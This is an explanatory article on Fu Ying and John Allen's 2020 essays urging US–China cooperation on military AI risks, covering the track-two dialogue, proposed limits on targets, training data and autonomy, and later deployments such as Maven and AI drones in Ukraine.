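# Fu Ying and John Allen's 2020 essay on US–China cooperation to reduce AI risks

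## The essay and the unofficial talks behind it

On 17 December 2020 Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, published two short essays under a single headline, one by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and the other by John Allen, a retired American general. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) asked their two countries to hold official talks on military AI and work towards common rules for it. For the previous 15 months they had led private meetings of Chinese and American experts on the same subject, and much of what they wrote describes those meetings.

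Fu and Allen write about AI-enabled weapons, a term that neither of them defines. It covers any weapon that uses AI for some function, such as finding, identifying or striking targets, whether or not a human decides to fire. A missile that uses AI to recognise the outline of a ship is AI-enabled even if an officer chose the ship. "Autonomous weapon" is a narrower term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

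In 2020 Fu chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She had been ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and had chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Allen was president of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. As a four-star Marine Corps general, he had commanded the NATO-led force and the American troops in Afghanistan.

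The meetings they led were a track-two dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. Official talks between serving representatives of the two governments are called track one. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, explains that track two is attractive because experts can look for places where policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" and can walk away from the results.

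Participants in the unofficial talks could not commit anyone to anything, but people in both governments had ways of hearing what they said. Xiao and Zhu (2024), both from CISS, write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. According to CISS, the Chinese project lead in 2021 was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university.

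### How the talks began

Allen describes a "marked absence" of sustained government-to-government dialogue on AI and national security at the time. He writes that the wider relationship had deteriorated so far that direct communication had broken down on a range of issues. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks while at Brookings, gives a similar account in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public Brookings event about the dialogue. He recalls that trust was very low and communication limited, especially on AI, and that people in both capitals had begun to talk of an arms race. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had convinced many observers that AI was improving fast enough to matter in war. Meserole feared a spiral in which one state invests heavily in a new military technology and its rival responds by doing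 the same. Without a way to explain their intentions, the two states could end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

On 9 July 2019, Fu moderated a session on AI and its governance at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua University runs in Beijing. According to CISS, the speakers included Tom Stefanick of Brookings, who thought AI unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future, and Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who warned that it could promote arms races. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, remembers that Brookings asked Fu after the session whether the two institutes could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first meeting took place that October.

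Meserole compared AI to nuclear weapons to explain why a global problem could be addressed first by just the United States and China. In his view, norms against the spread of nuclear weapons emerged between the two superpowers before reaching other countries. He and his colleagues hoped that norms for AI could spread the same way from two leading AI powers.

The teams met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the Munich Security Conference. They held their third meeting online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. Its exact date is uncertain, as CISS (2020), a report written that week, gives 26–27 October, Beijing time, while a later CISS page gives 31 October. Before the online meeting, members of both teams had worked in groups on limits for targets, on proportionality and human supervision, on training data and on international norms, and had exchanged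 their findings. Allen later summarised the whole dialogue under the same headings.

Fu and Allen name four organisers: CISS, Brookings, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, CISS and Brookings convened the experts, while Berggruen and Minderoo funded the talks. Berggruen also owns the magazine that published the essays, a connection that its editor, Gardels, states openly in his companion article, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*.

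The participants had agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential until the essays appeared. Meserole thinks this privacy reduced the pressure on participants and helped the two sides trust each other. However, CISS's summary of the third meeting, dated 30 October, had already listed the topics and some points of agreement. Zheng reported in *China-US relations*, for the South China Morning Post, that Fu spoke at a forum at Tsinghua the day after the essays appeared and called for a "very inclusive international governance committee" to draw up norms.

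### What each author wrote

Fu and Allen share a short introduction about the meetings, then write separately and sign only their own sections. Some experts want a blanket ban on weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously, but Fu expects a global consensus on one to be hard to reach and any negotiations to drag on. At the rate AI is developing, she writes, "militarization is all but inevitable". She would rather hold AI-enabled weapons to existing international law and have countries cooperate on preventing the worst risks.

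Fu sees three dangers. First, technical defects may leave an attacker unable to confine a strike to its target, so that civilians suffer and the conflict escalates. Second, bias can enter training data and algorithms, or a foreign state can contaminate the data, leading commanders to act on false reconnaissance. The third, which she calls the "ultimate challenge", is the difficulty of teamwork between humans and machines. In her account, AI cannot reproduce human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values, and its reasoning is hard to interpret, so its lack of common sense could magnify a crisis on the battlefield.

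Allen's half is closer to minutes of the talks. He lists four focus areas, and phrases each of them as questions:

- **Off-limits targets.** Do AI-enabled weapons need new restrictions on what they may attack, or even "AI-free zones"?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can countries use both to avoid unintended escalation?
- **Off-limits data.** Should there be limits on the data used to train such weapons, and agreements against corrupting another country's training data?
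- **International norm-building.** What part, if any, should the United States and China play in it?

He then gives three points that both teams affirmed. The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular with distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not attacking when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain). Developers and operators would both need training and bear responsibility. The weapons should also operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", given their technical limitations, and the two sides should keep talking.

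The result is modest compared with the four focus areas. The affirmed points apply existing law to a new kind of weapon and leave open how much oversight is "appropriate". All the proposed new limits, such as a list of protected targets or a promise not to tamper with training data, were still open questions. The teams found it easier to agree about the technology itself. They worried that machine-learning systems fail in unexpected ways, that their speed could escalate a conflict quickly, and that non-state groups might get hold of them, so they concluded that countries need more testing and more research into AI whose workings people can explain.

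Fu's account of the agreement is less clear. She writes that both sides agreed on the need for military restraint. In the next sentence she says countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", but not whether the Americans accepted that too. Allen mentions no such prohibition. Fu does make clear that the Chinese participants pressed for countries to assume legal responsibilities and promote international norms on military AI, and that they proposed grading weapons by degree of autonomy, with five levels as an example.

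Other accounts of the same talks go further than Allen's. According to CISS's October summary, the participants agreed that humans should supervise autonomous decision-making by AI "always" and "throughout the process", and that the two countries should build a mechanism for managing AI-related crises. Gardels writes of human commanders "always in the loop". Allen's wording is the most cautious of the three. It is also the safest guide to what the American side had accepted, because he led that side and was stating what both teams affirmed.

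The understandings reached in the talks were not binding, and Allen notes that they reflect the views of the experts involved and "not necessarily their respective governments". He also says that national security technology experts in the two countries agree more than they disagree about the risks of AI. That may be true, but the only evidence he offers is the talks, and people who join such talks are probably more willing than most to find agreement.

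### Memos, scenarios and games

In the early rounds, each side wrote a memo setting out its understanding of a topic and circulated it before the meeting. Meserole thinks the most useful memos were about failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong. If each side believes that the other does not understand how easily these systems fail and is therefore building them without safeguards, each has a reason to cut corners to avoid falling behind. A memo in which the other side's experts describe the failure modes correctly weakens that reason but may not remove it, because a country's armed forces may not act on what its scholars understand.

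The talks then turned to scenarios because, according to Xiao and Zhu, there were too few real cases of military AI to discuss. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution and wrote many of the scenarios, wanted to get participants away from their scripts. She began with simple hypotheticals, though even the first set combined AI with the use of nuclear weapons. She found that hypotheticals let participants talk about subjects they would have struggled to discuss directly.

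At the fifth round, in October 2021, more than 20 participants worked through five short scenarios in which autonomy or AI leads to escalation. Over the years the teams have also considered autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, AI-made disinformation, and large models that advise commanders in battle. Each side supplied some of the scenarios. According to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the two sides had agreed by early 2024 to set up a working group on scenarios, whose tasks included finding risk factors and devising emergency procedures.

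At in-person meetings, the scenarios became games. Chinese and American players were on the same team and faced a conventional war in which an AI-enabled system made a mistake that threatened to escalate the fighting. Schneider made sure players couldn't tell whether the country in the story was China or the United States. This let them think about how to contain the accident without first having to defend their own side.

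Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, had the impression that nobody wanted events to slip out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. In his view, the technology gives commanders better information faster but adds uncertainties that can lead to escalation. Schneider says the games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions. The two sides proposed different scenarios, which showed where each saw the greatest danger, but she did not say how the scenarios differed.

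All of this comes from people who designed, played or hosted the games, and they have an interest in the dialogue's success. Schneider says that she could have written games about competition but chose to write about dangers that both countries share. Players on a mixed team, with no national advantage to win, will prefer to stop an accident from spreading. The exercises are decent evidence that experts from the two countries can reason together about a crisis, but much weaker evidence of what either government would do in a real one, when it would know whose weapon had misfired.

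### The dialogue since 2020

Fu and Allen wrote after three rounds of talks. The two institutes had held nine by February 2024 and 11 by January 2025, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, put the total at 14 in June 2026. That is about one round every six months since 2019, through a pandemic and three US administrations. But Xiao says new sanctions made the meetings harder, and Ryan Hass, the American project lead in 2021, recalls meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden steps forward.

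Allen was still opening the meetings in October 2021. By January 2025 the American delegation was led by Colin Kahl, Biden's former under secretary of defense for policy. Kahl said he had led the team for "the past couple of years".

The agenda has also changed. At the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, the teams worked on ranking AI risks by tier and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS (2025). More than 40 members met in Munich in February 2026 and discussed loss of control over AI, its misuse by non-state actors, and its effects on nuclear and biological security. CISS (2026) does not mention conventional weapons, the main concern of the 2020 essays, in its summary of the Munich meeting.

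The two sides now publish more, though usually in parallel, much as Fu and Allen did. Their glossaries of AI terms, which began to appear in 2024, list each side's definitions separately. A later paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, brings together four members of the two delegations, each writing under their own name. In it, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: a technical failure or a government's decision, the action of the weapon or other system, the resulting harm, and the injured state's response. If that response relies on more AI-enabled systems, it creates new chances for failure, which can keep the crisis going.

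Sisson, the American who proposed the model, then asks which causes the two governments should tackle first. The governments could rank the causes by probability and seriousness, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. She finds no basis for trusting one method over the others. Sun Chenghao of CISS would start with systems close to deployment and monitor the rest. Kahl suggests practical steps such as giving notice of exercises with drone swarms.

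Xiao, the fourth contributor, doubts that any of this can go far while the two countries distrust each other, and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Edelman, by contrast, says the dialogue has run on mutual interest, without mutual trust. The 14 rounds held so far support his view as far as talks between experts are concerned, but they don't settle the harder question of whether two governments could accept limits on their weapons without mutual trust.

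## Limits on targets, data and machine decisions

In their 2020 essay, Fu and Allen discussed three limits that the United States and China could place on military AI: targets that AI-enabled weapons may not attack, data that militaries may not use or corrupt, and decisions that a machine may not make alone. Existing law already forbids some of this, so each proposal's value depends on what it would add.

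### Off-limits targets

The rule of distinction already protects civilians from attack with any weapon. Its main modern text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds China. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts distinction as customary law. A working school is therefore already off limits to AI-enabled weapons. Putting schools on a list of forbidden targets would not change the law, but it might give engineers a fixed set of places to program weapons not to attack.

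A list would change more where the law has no fixed answer, as with a power grid that serves both a hospital and an airbase. Under the protocol, an object becomes a military target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The grid can meet that test because the base uses it. The proportionality rule then requires the commander to judge whether the expected civilian harm, including foreseeable deaths in the hospital, would be excessive compared with the advantage of grounding the base's aircraft. The answer may depend on whether the hospital has generators, or whether a strike could cut only the line that feeds the base.

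If the grid were on an off-limits list, AI-enabled weapons could not attack it under any circumstances, so machines would not have to make a judgement that Fu doubts they can make. But the list would not cover other weapons, so a commander could still hit the grid with an unguided bomb, which might do more harm than an AI-guided missile aimed at a single transformer. A better rule might limit the decision instead, letting AI-enabled weapons attack a shared grid only after a named person has approved that particular strike.

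Allen does not suggest where an "AI-free zone" might be. A zone would protect warships and bases as well as civilians, so it would mainly help prevent escalation, perhaps in a strait that both navies patrol. But the term "AI-enabled" is broad. If it includes software that helps a crew classify radar contacts, a zone could exclude many modern warships. A ban on autonomous weapons in the same strait would be narrower and easier to accept.

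Nuclear command systems may be the best candidate for a list of off-limits targets. They are military, so the law of war's principle of distinction does not protect them, yet an attack on them could start a nuclear war. In the joint paper by members of the two delegations, Kahl proposes a mutual pledge that neither country will use AI to disrupt the systems through which the other commands its nuclear forces and communicates with them. The problem with the power grid also arises here because, as Sun points out in the same paper, some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A navy that used AI to jam a satellite in a conventional battle might break the pledge without meaning to. Sun thinks separating the two kinds of system may be impractical, and would rather improve how each side judges the other's intentions during a crisis.

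Some of these targets can also be attacked with software alone. Brookings suggested in 2024 that officials discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids and air traffic control. A rule written only for weapons might not cover such attacks. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not apply to autonomous cyber tools.

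### Off-limits data

Fu is mostly concerned with the data that a country gathers for its own weapons. She wants militaries to collect enough of it, to do so lawfully, to label it accurately and to watch for contamination. An armed force already has reason to do most of this, because a badly trained weapon misses its targets. Fu doesn't say how much data is enough, and a figure alone would mean little, since a million pictures of tanks in the desert may not prepare a system to recognize tanks in snow.

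Allen does not say which types of data might be off limits for training, but civilians' medical records or phone locations would be plausible examples. Such a limit could conflict with Fu's wish for a large quantity of data, because a system needs examples of civilian life to learn what it must not attack. Allen also raises the idea of agreements against data poisoning, which means corrupting an AI system's training data so that the system makes mistakes the attacker wants, such as taking civilian targets for military ones.

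An invented example shows how much damage a small change can do. Suppose a system watches 100 military and 9,900 civilian vehicles and correctly identifies 99% of each kind. It flags 99 military vehicles as military, but also 99 civilian ones. Now suppose an enemy poisons the training data, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% and changes nothing else.

| | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
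|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Poisoned data | 99 | 297 | 25% |

Civilian vehicles are so common that half the flags are wrong even before anyone tampers with the data. After the poisoning, three in four are wrong. The system still judges 97% of civilian vehicles correctly, so an ordinary test might miss the problem. In a trial with 100 vehicles of each kind, the clean system would produce one false alarm on average and the poisoned system three, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers would need a much larger trial, with a realistic mix of vehicles, to be confident that something was wrong.

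An enemy might have a political motive for such an attack. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary in a letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. The host country might then restrict American access to its bases. Gallego cites no case of this happening.

The law of war has no specific rule on training data, and existing policy covers Fu's concerns better than Allen's. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and understand a weapon's data sources. Before most autonomous weapons enter service, officials must also check that someone is monitoring changes in the data the weapons receive. These rules apply to American weapons, so a promise not to poison Chinese data would be new.

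It would be hard to persuade governments to accept a complete ban on data poisoning. Teaching an enemy's system to overlook tanks works much like camouflage, which the law of war allows. A ban only on poisoning that invites attacks on civilians, such as teaching a system to see buses as tanks, would restrict armed forces less. Even this ban would need a way to tell sabotage from accident. The directive's definition of failure includes coding errors and human mistakes as well as enemy cyberattacks, infiltrated supply chains and decoys, and investigators may not know which of these caused an attack on a bus. Sisson separates technical failures from deliberate and accidental "disruption of function", a category that includes corruption. Kahl suggests that the two governments agree on definitions of these acts, a modest step without which a ban on poisoning could hardly work.

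### Two meanings of proportionality

Fu and Allen both write about proportionality, but they mean different rules. Fu starts from the UN Charter, which allows states to use force in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. She writes that a state defending itself must match the scale of its force to the seriousness of the attack or threat. Allen pairs proportionality with distinction, so he means the law-of-war limit on civilian harm.

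The same act can satisfy one rule and break the other. Suppose one navy shoots down another's drone, and the second navy responds by sinking a destroyer far from any civilians. That harms no civilians, but it is probably far too large a response to the loss of a drone. A single missile fired back at a launcher in a crowded market might not be too large a response, but it could harm civilians.

The two meanings of proportionality also require different people to stay in charge. An officer close to the fighting can weigh civilian harm in each strike. Political leaders are usually the ones to judge whether a reply is too large, because they know what else is happening in the conflict. A weapon's software has little of that information. Allen himself mixes the two meanings when he asks how proportionality could help avoid unintended escalation, which is closer to Fu's concern. If the two governments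 promised only "proportionality", each could have a different rule in mind.

### Grading autonomy and restricting decision aids

Fu lists the five levels of autonomy in the Chinese side's example as semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. She does not define them. The names resemble those in the car industry's scale for self-driving, in which each level depends on how much of the driving the system does and when a person must take over.

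A ship's missile defence system might have three modes. In manual mode, an officer approves every shot. In supervised mode, the system fires unless the officer stops it. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that moves like an incoming missile, because a large salvo may leave only seconds to react. A crew member can change the same weapon from manual to automatic by turning a switch. A rule against "highly automated" weapons would therefore have to apply to modes, and to the situations in which crews may use them, since automatic fire is much more dangerous to civilians under a busy airline route than over an empty ocean.

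Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a weapon with any autonomous mode counts as an autonomous weapon, regardless of how its crew normally uses it. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials. But a system defending a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack doesn't need that approval if it fires only at equipment and an operator can stop it. These conditions on purpose, target and supervision are more informative than an autonomy level from one to five.

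Taken literally, Fu's call to prohibit decision aids "not cognizant of responsibility or risk" would ban every current system, including software that warns a commander about a nearby hospital. A model can estimate a risk and write fluently about responsibility, but it cannot be held responsible for its advice as an officer can. A workable version would put the duty on people by allowing a decision aid only if its makers have tested how it handles risk and a named person is accountable for acting on its advice.

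Current rules leave a gap for decision aids. The directive applies only to weapons, but a program that recommends targets can shape an attack as much as the missile can. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system. Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would prevent such tools' recommendations from causing friendly fire. Fu was right to worry about this, although her wording would not work as a rule.

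### How the two governments define autonomous weapons

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense directive uses a broad definition, under which a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A type of target does not count as a specific group, so a missile sent after one known flotilla is semi-autonomous, but a missile sent to find any destroyer of a certain class is autonomous.

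The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, objects that the directive never makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate", and Allen's wording has the same weakness.

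These definitions date from January 2023 and may have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. That policy leaves suppliers little room to set limits beyond existing law.

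China's definition of a forbidden weapon is much narrower. In a working paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China (2022) listed five basic characteristics of "unacceptable" systems:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
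- **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China had put forward the same five features in 2018, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban. Such a ban would restrict China very little, because few commanders would want a weapon with all five features and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

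The Chinese scheme also leaves a gap between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons. "Acceptable" weapons must always remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. An armed drone that hunts only enemy radars, does not learn and cannot be recalled is not "unacceptable", because it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves. But it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can intervene. Under the American directive, the same drone is plainly an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior review. The American rules cover more weapons but let officials approve them, while China completely bans a type of weapon that may never exist.

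### The parallel glossaries

According to Brookings (2025), participants in the unofficial talks found early on that, without shared definitions, they could not understand precisely what the other side meant. They chose to compare definitions instead of negotiating common ones, starting with six terms in February 2024. The results are Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Both quote government documents, but the American experts state that none of their definitions is official, and the Chinese experts fill some gaps with their own wording.

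| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | The directive's definition | China's division into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to act lawfully, and have proper training and a tested weapon | Not an official military term; a person confirms critical steps, including before a strike |
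| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | People can direct, supervise, suspend or stop a system, and bear final responsibility |

The entries on meaningful human control differ most in practice. The Chinese experts want a person to confirm before a strike, which would rule out the automatic mode of the ship's missile defence. The American version could allow that mode if a trained officer switched it on knowing what it would do. The Chinese reading is also much stricter than China's position at the UN. The Chinese glossary's entry on authorisation is less strict, and lets people give an AI system authority to make decisions within set limits and under supervision.

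Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was about "understanding why we define things differently". The published glossaries give few reasons for the differences, so probably only the participants gained most of that understanding. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

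### What the joint paper recommends

The delegations' joint paper of 2025 contains no agreed list of recommendations. Both Chinese contributors call for "red lines", but they use the term differently. Sun means military uses of AI that the major powers should all treat as forbidden, though he does not list them. Xiao means sensitive areas in which the two countries cannot cooperate, which each should mark out clearly and avoid expanding.

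Sun is more specific about human control. For nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, he would require a person to approve the system's actions or to supervise them with the power to intervene. He thinks some surveillance and supply systems could gradually run without constant human control. He also warns that people often have only a symbolic role in systems nominally under human control. An example would be an officer who has two seconds to veto a missile launch. Sun therefore wants states to show that their human control is real, which is a higher standard than any in the 2020 essays.

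Kahl offers the most practical list, and nothing on it would require either country to give up a weapon. He suggests that the two countries work together to categorize failures and incidents, share their principles for testing military AI but not their code, and agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled system does something unintended. They could also promise not to use AI to fake official messages, and set up ways to verify voices and texts during a crisis.

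Allen's boldest proposal is for both countries to pledge that no weapon will fire without a person's authorisation during routine peacetime encounters, such as when aircraft intercept each other or a warship shadows a rival. The ship's missile defence would stay in manual mode on ordinary patrols, but crews could still use the other modes in war. The pledge avoids the main problem with the five levels because it restricts what crews do in a particular situation rather than how the weapon is designed. It would be hardest to keep when an encounter stops feeling routine, because a captain who expects an attack will want to switch back to automatic mode.

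## The case for agreeing before deployment

In Fu and Allen's essay, it is mainly Allen who explains why the two governments should hurry. Put in order, his argument runs like this:

1. The United States and China are in a security dilemma. Each watches the other develop AI-enabled weapons and struggles to judge what the progress means.
2. If the governments do not talk, stories about an arms race will put more strain on the relationship.
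3. Limits become harder to accept once armed forces have built a weapon into their plans and doctrine, especially if it cost a lot to develop.
4. In 2020 most AI-enabled weapons were still immature, and armed forces had not deployed them widely.
5. National security technology experts in the two countries agree about the risks more than they disagree.
6. Both governments should therefore look for practical agreements now, before the security dilemma gets worse and the opportunity disappears.

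Allen cites cybersecurity as a cautionary example, where serious debate began only after the world had built its networks and attackers had exploited them. Fu used the same example in her speech at Tsinghua the next day. According to CISS (2020), she added that consensus on governing nuclear weapons had also come too late, and hoped that this time the rules would stay ahead of the technology.

### The security dilemma

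In a security dilemma, one state arms to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. This assumes that both states are mainly defensive, which is questionable for the United States and China. If China wants to be able to take Taiwan by force and the United States wants to be able to stop it, their fears of each other are fairly accurate, and explaining their intentions will not remove those fears. Talks could still help prevent an accidental war, the danger that worries Fu and Allen most.

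Some experts also doubt that there is an arms race. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre call such concerns "overblown". Military spending on AI was modest, and they thought it looked like the routine adoption of a new technology. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre puts AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and says the real competition is over which armed forces can adopt AI successfully.

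A security dilemma can arise without huge budgets. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state may cut its testing short because it fears others will deploy first, which gives the others a reason to do the same. They call this a "race to the bottom" on safety. Software may make the problem worse, because satellite photos can show missile launchers but not how good the missiles' guidance code is.

The memos on how AI fails, which Meserole described at the 2025 Brookings event, are a good argument for talking. Even if neither side trusts the other or promises anything, the memos can ease each side's fear that its rival is building AI carelessly, and so reduce the motive to cut corners.

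But the memos can only change the minds of people who read and believe them. In 2021, after three rounds of talks, the US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, judged in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that Russia and China were likely to field AI-enabled systems tested less rigorously than American ones. That is very close to the belief Meserole wanted to correct. The commission may have been right, and memos would do little to change the mind of a general who mainly fears being second.

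### Early limits and late ones

Allen's claim that early limits are easier to accept makes sense. Before deployment, no unit has trained with the weapon, few companies depend on selling it, and neither country knows which will gain more from it. That uncertainty can also work against a deal, because a government may not want to give up what could turn out to be its best weapon.

The historical evidence for Allen's view is mixed. Horowitz and Scharre note that around 1900 governments correctly foresaw the dangers of air-delivered weapons and poison gas, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons as they matured. Restraint also often collapsed in wartime. By contrast, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how easily a confrontation could escalate, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit several kinds of weapon they had already built. Governments may be easier to persuade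 after a frightening crisis than before a weapon is deployed. Fu's remark about nuclear weapons is a fair reply, because the two superpowers had to survive the crisis before they could agree on those limits.

Rules about a weapon's design are the most likely to go out of date. A rule written in 2020 for image-recognition software would probably not have covered the large language models that came later. Rules about conduct last longer, such as those in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for how American and Soviet crews should behave when they met. The commission suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

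Allen's point about development costs is weaker than his point about plans and doctrine. Many drones are cheap, and a software update can quickly remove a function. Retraining an armed force that has reorganised around that function is much harder.

### What armed forces have deployed since 2020

Allen wrote only that "most" of these weapons were immature. According to the commission, American weapons had used some autonomous functions for more than eight decades, and the Chinese company Ziyan was already advertising an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous strikes. The United States had also tried AI targeting in Somalia under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, though the rise alone does not prove that AI caused it.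 The investigation finds no evidence that AI reduced the harm.

American targeting software is already in use, so it is too late to reach an agreement before its deployment. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and choose targets, but does not fire weapons itself. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used it in the war against Iran that began in February 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at once and planners had probably chosen some of the targets beforehand.

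The war also made the Maven Smart System more popular. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

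This is the kind of dependence Allen predicted. If the Pentagon gave up Maven now, commanders would lose the new system and might not be able to go back to the old ones. But the two governments could still agree on how people use such software, for example by requiring a named officer to review each target. The case for doing so is stronger than it was in 2020. Former officials told O'Connor that the humans behind these systems may be unable to keep up.

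It is probably also too late to reach an agreement before small AI-powered attack drones are deployed, at least in Ukraine. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones, and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Ukrainian reports differ on how much the drones already do without an operator. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), from the news agency UNN, says AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets despite jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. The headline on Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda describes drones that find and hit a target "already without an operator". Both could be true if an operator chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack alone after jamming cuts the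 link.

It would be hard to persuade either side during the war to make its drones abandon an attack whenever they lost contact with a person, because that rule would benefit the side with better jammers. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* shows how a country under attack sees the issue, and its page title includes the question of whether ethics is "a luxury".

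China is harder to judge because it is not fighting a war. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes China's study of the fighting as the most systematic by any outside power, but notes the limits of learning from someone else's war. In September 2026, a research institute of CETC, a state-owned electronics company, said China was moving from small demonstrations of drone swarms to "systematic deployment and large-scale application", according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The institute works on the technology and has reason to sound confident, though it also warned that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat.

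So the chance to agree on limits for Chinese swarms may be shrinking but is not clearly gone. There is a better chance to agree on rules for encounters between American and Chinese autonomous ships or aircraft, because neither country has used them to fight the other. There is also still a chance to agree on limits for AI in nuclear launch decisions, where experts on both sides want people to stay in control.

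### Whether experts can speak for armed forces

At the Brookings event, a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared. Jacquelyn Schneider said she didn't think anybody on the panel or in the dialogue could "speak directly for either side's military". She added that the United States had published its policies and that participants were still waiting for the Chinese equivalents. Allen's claim about agreement therefore applies to people who study these weapons, and gives little evidence about the officers who would order or use them.

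DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, think drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command and point to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide more for themselves. Letting officers at the front decide would still leave humans in control, but an armed force that wants to move faster will resent every extra approval.

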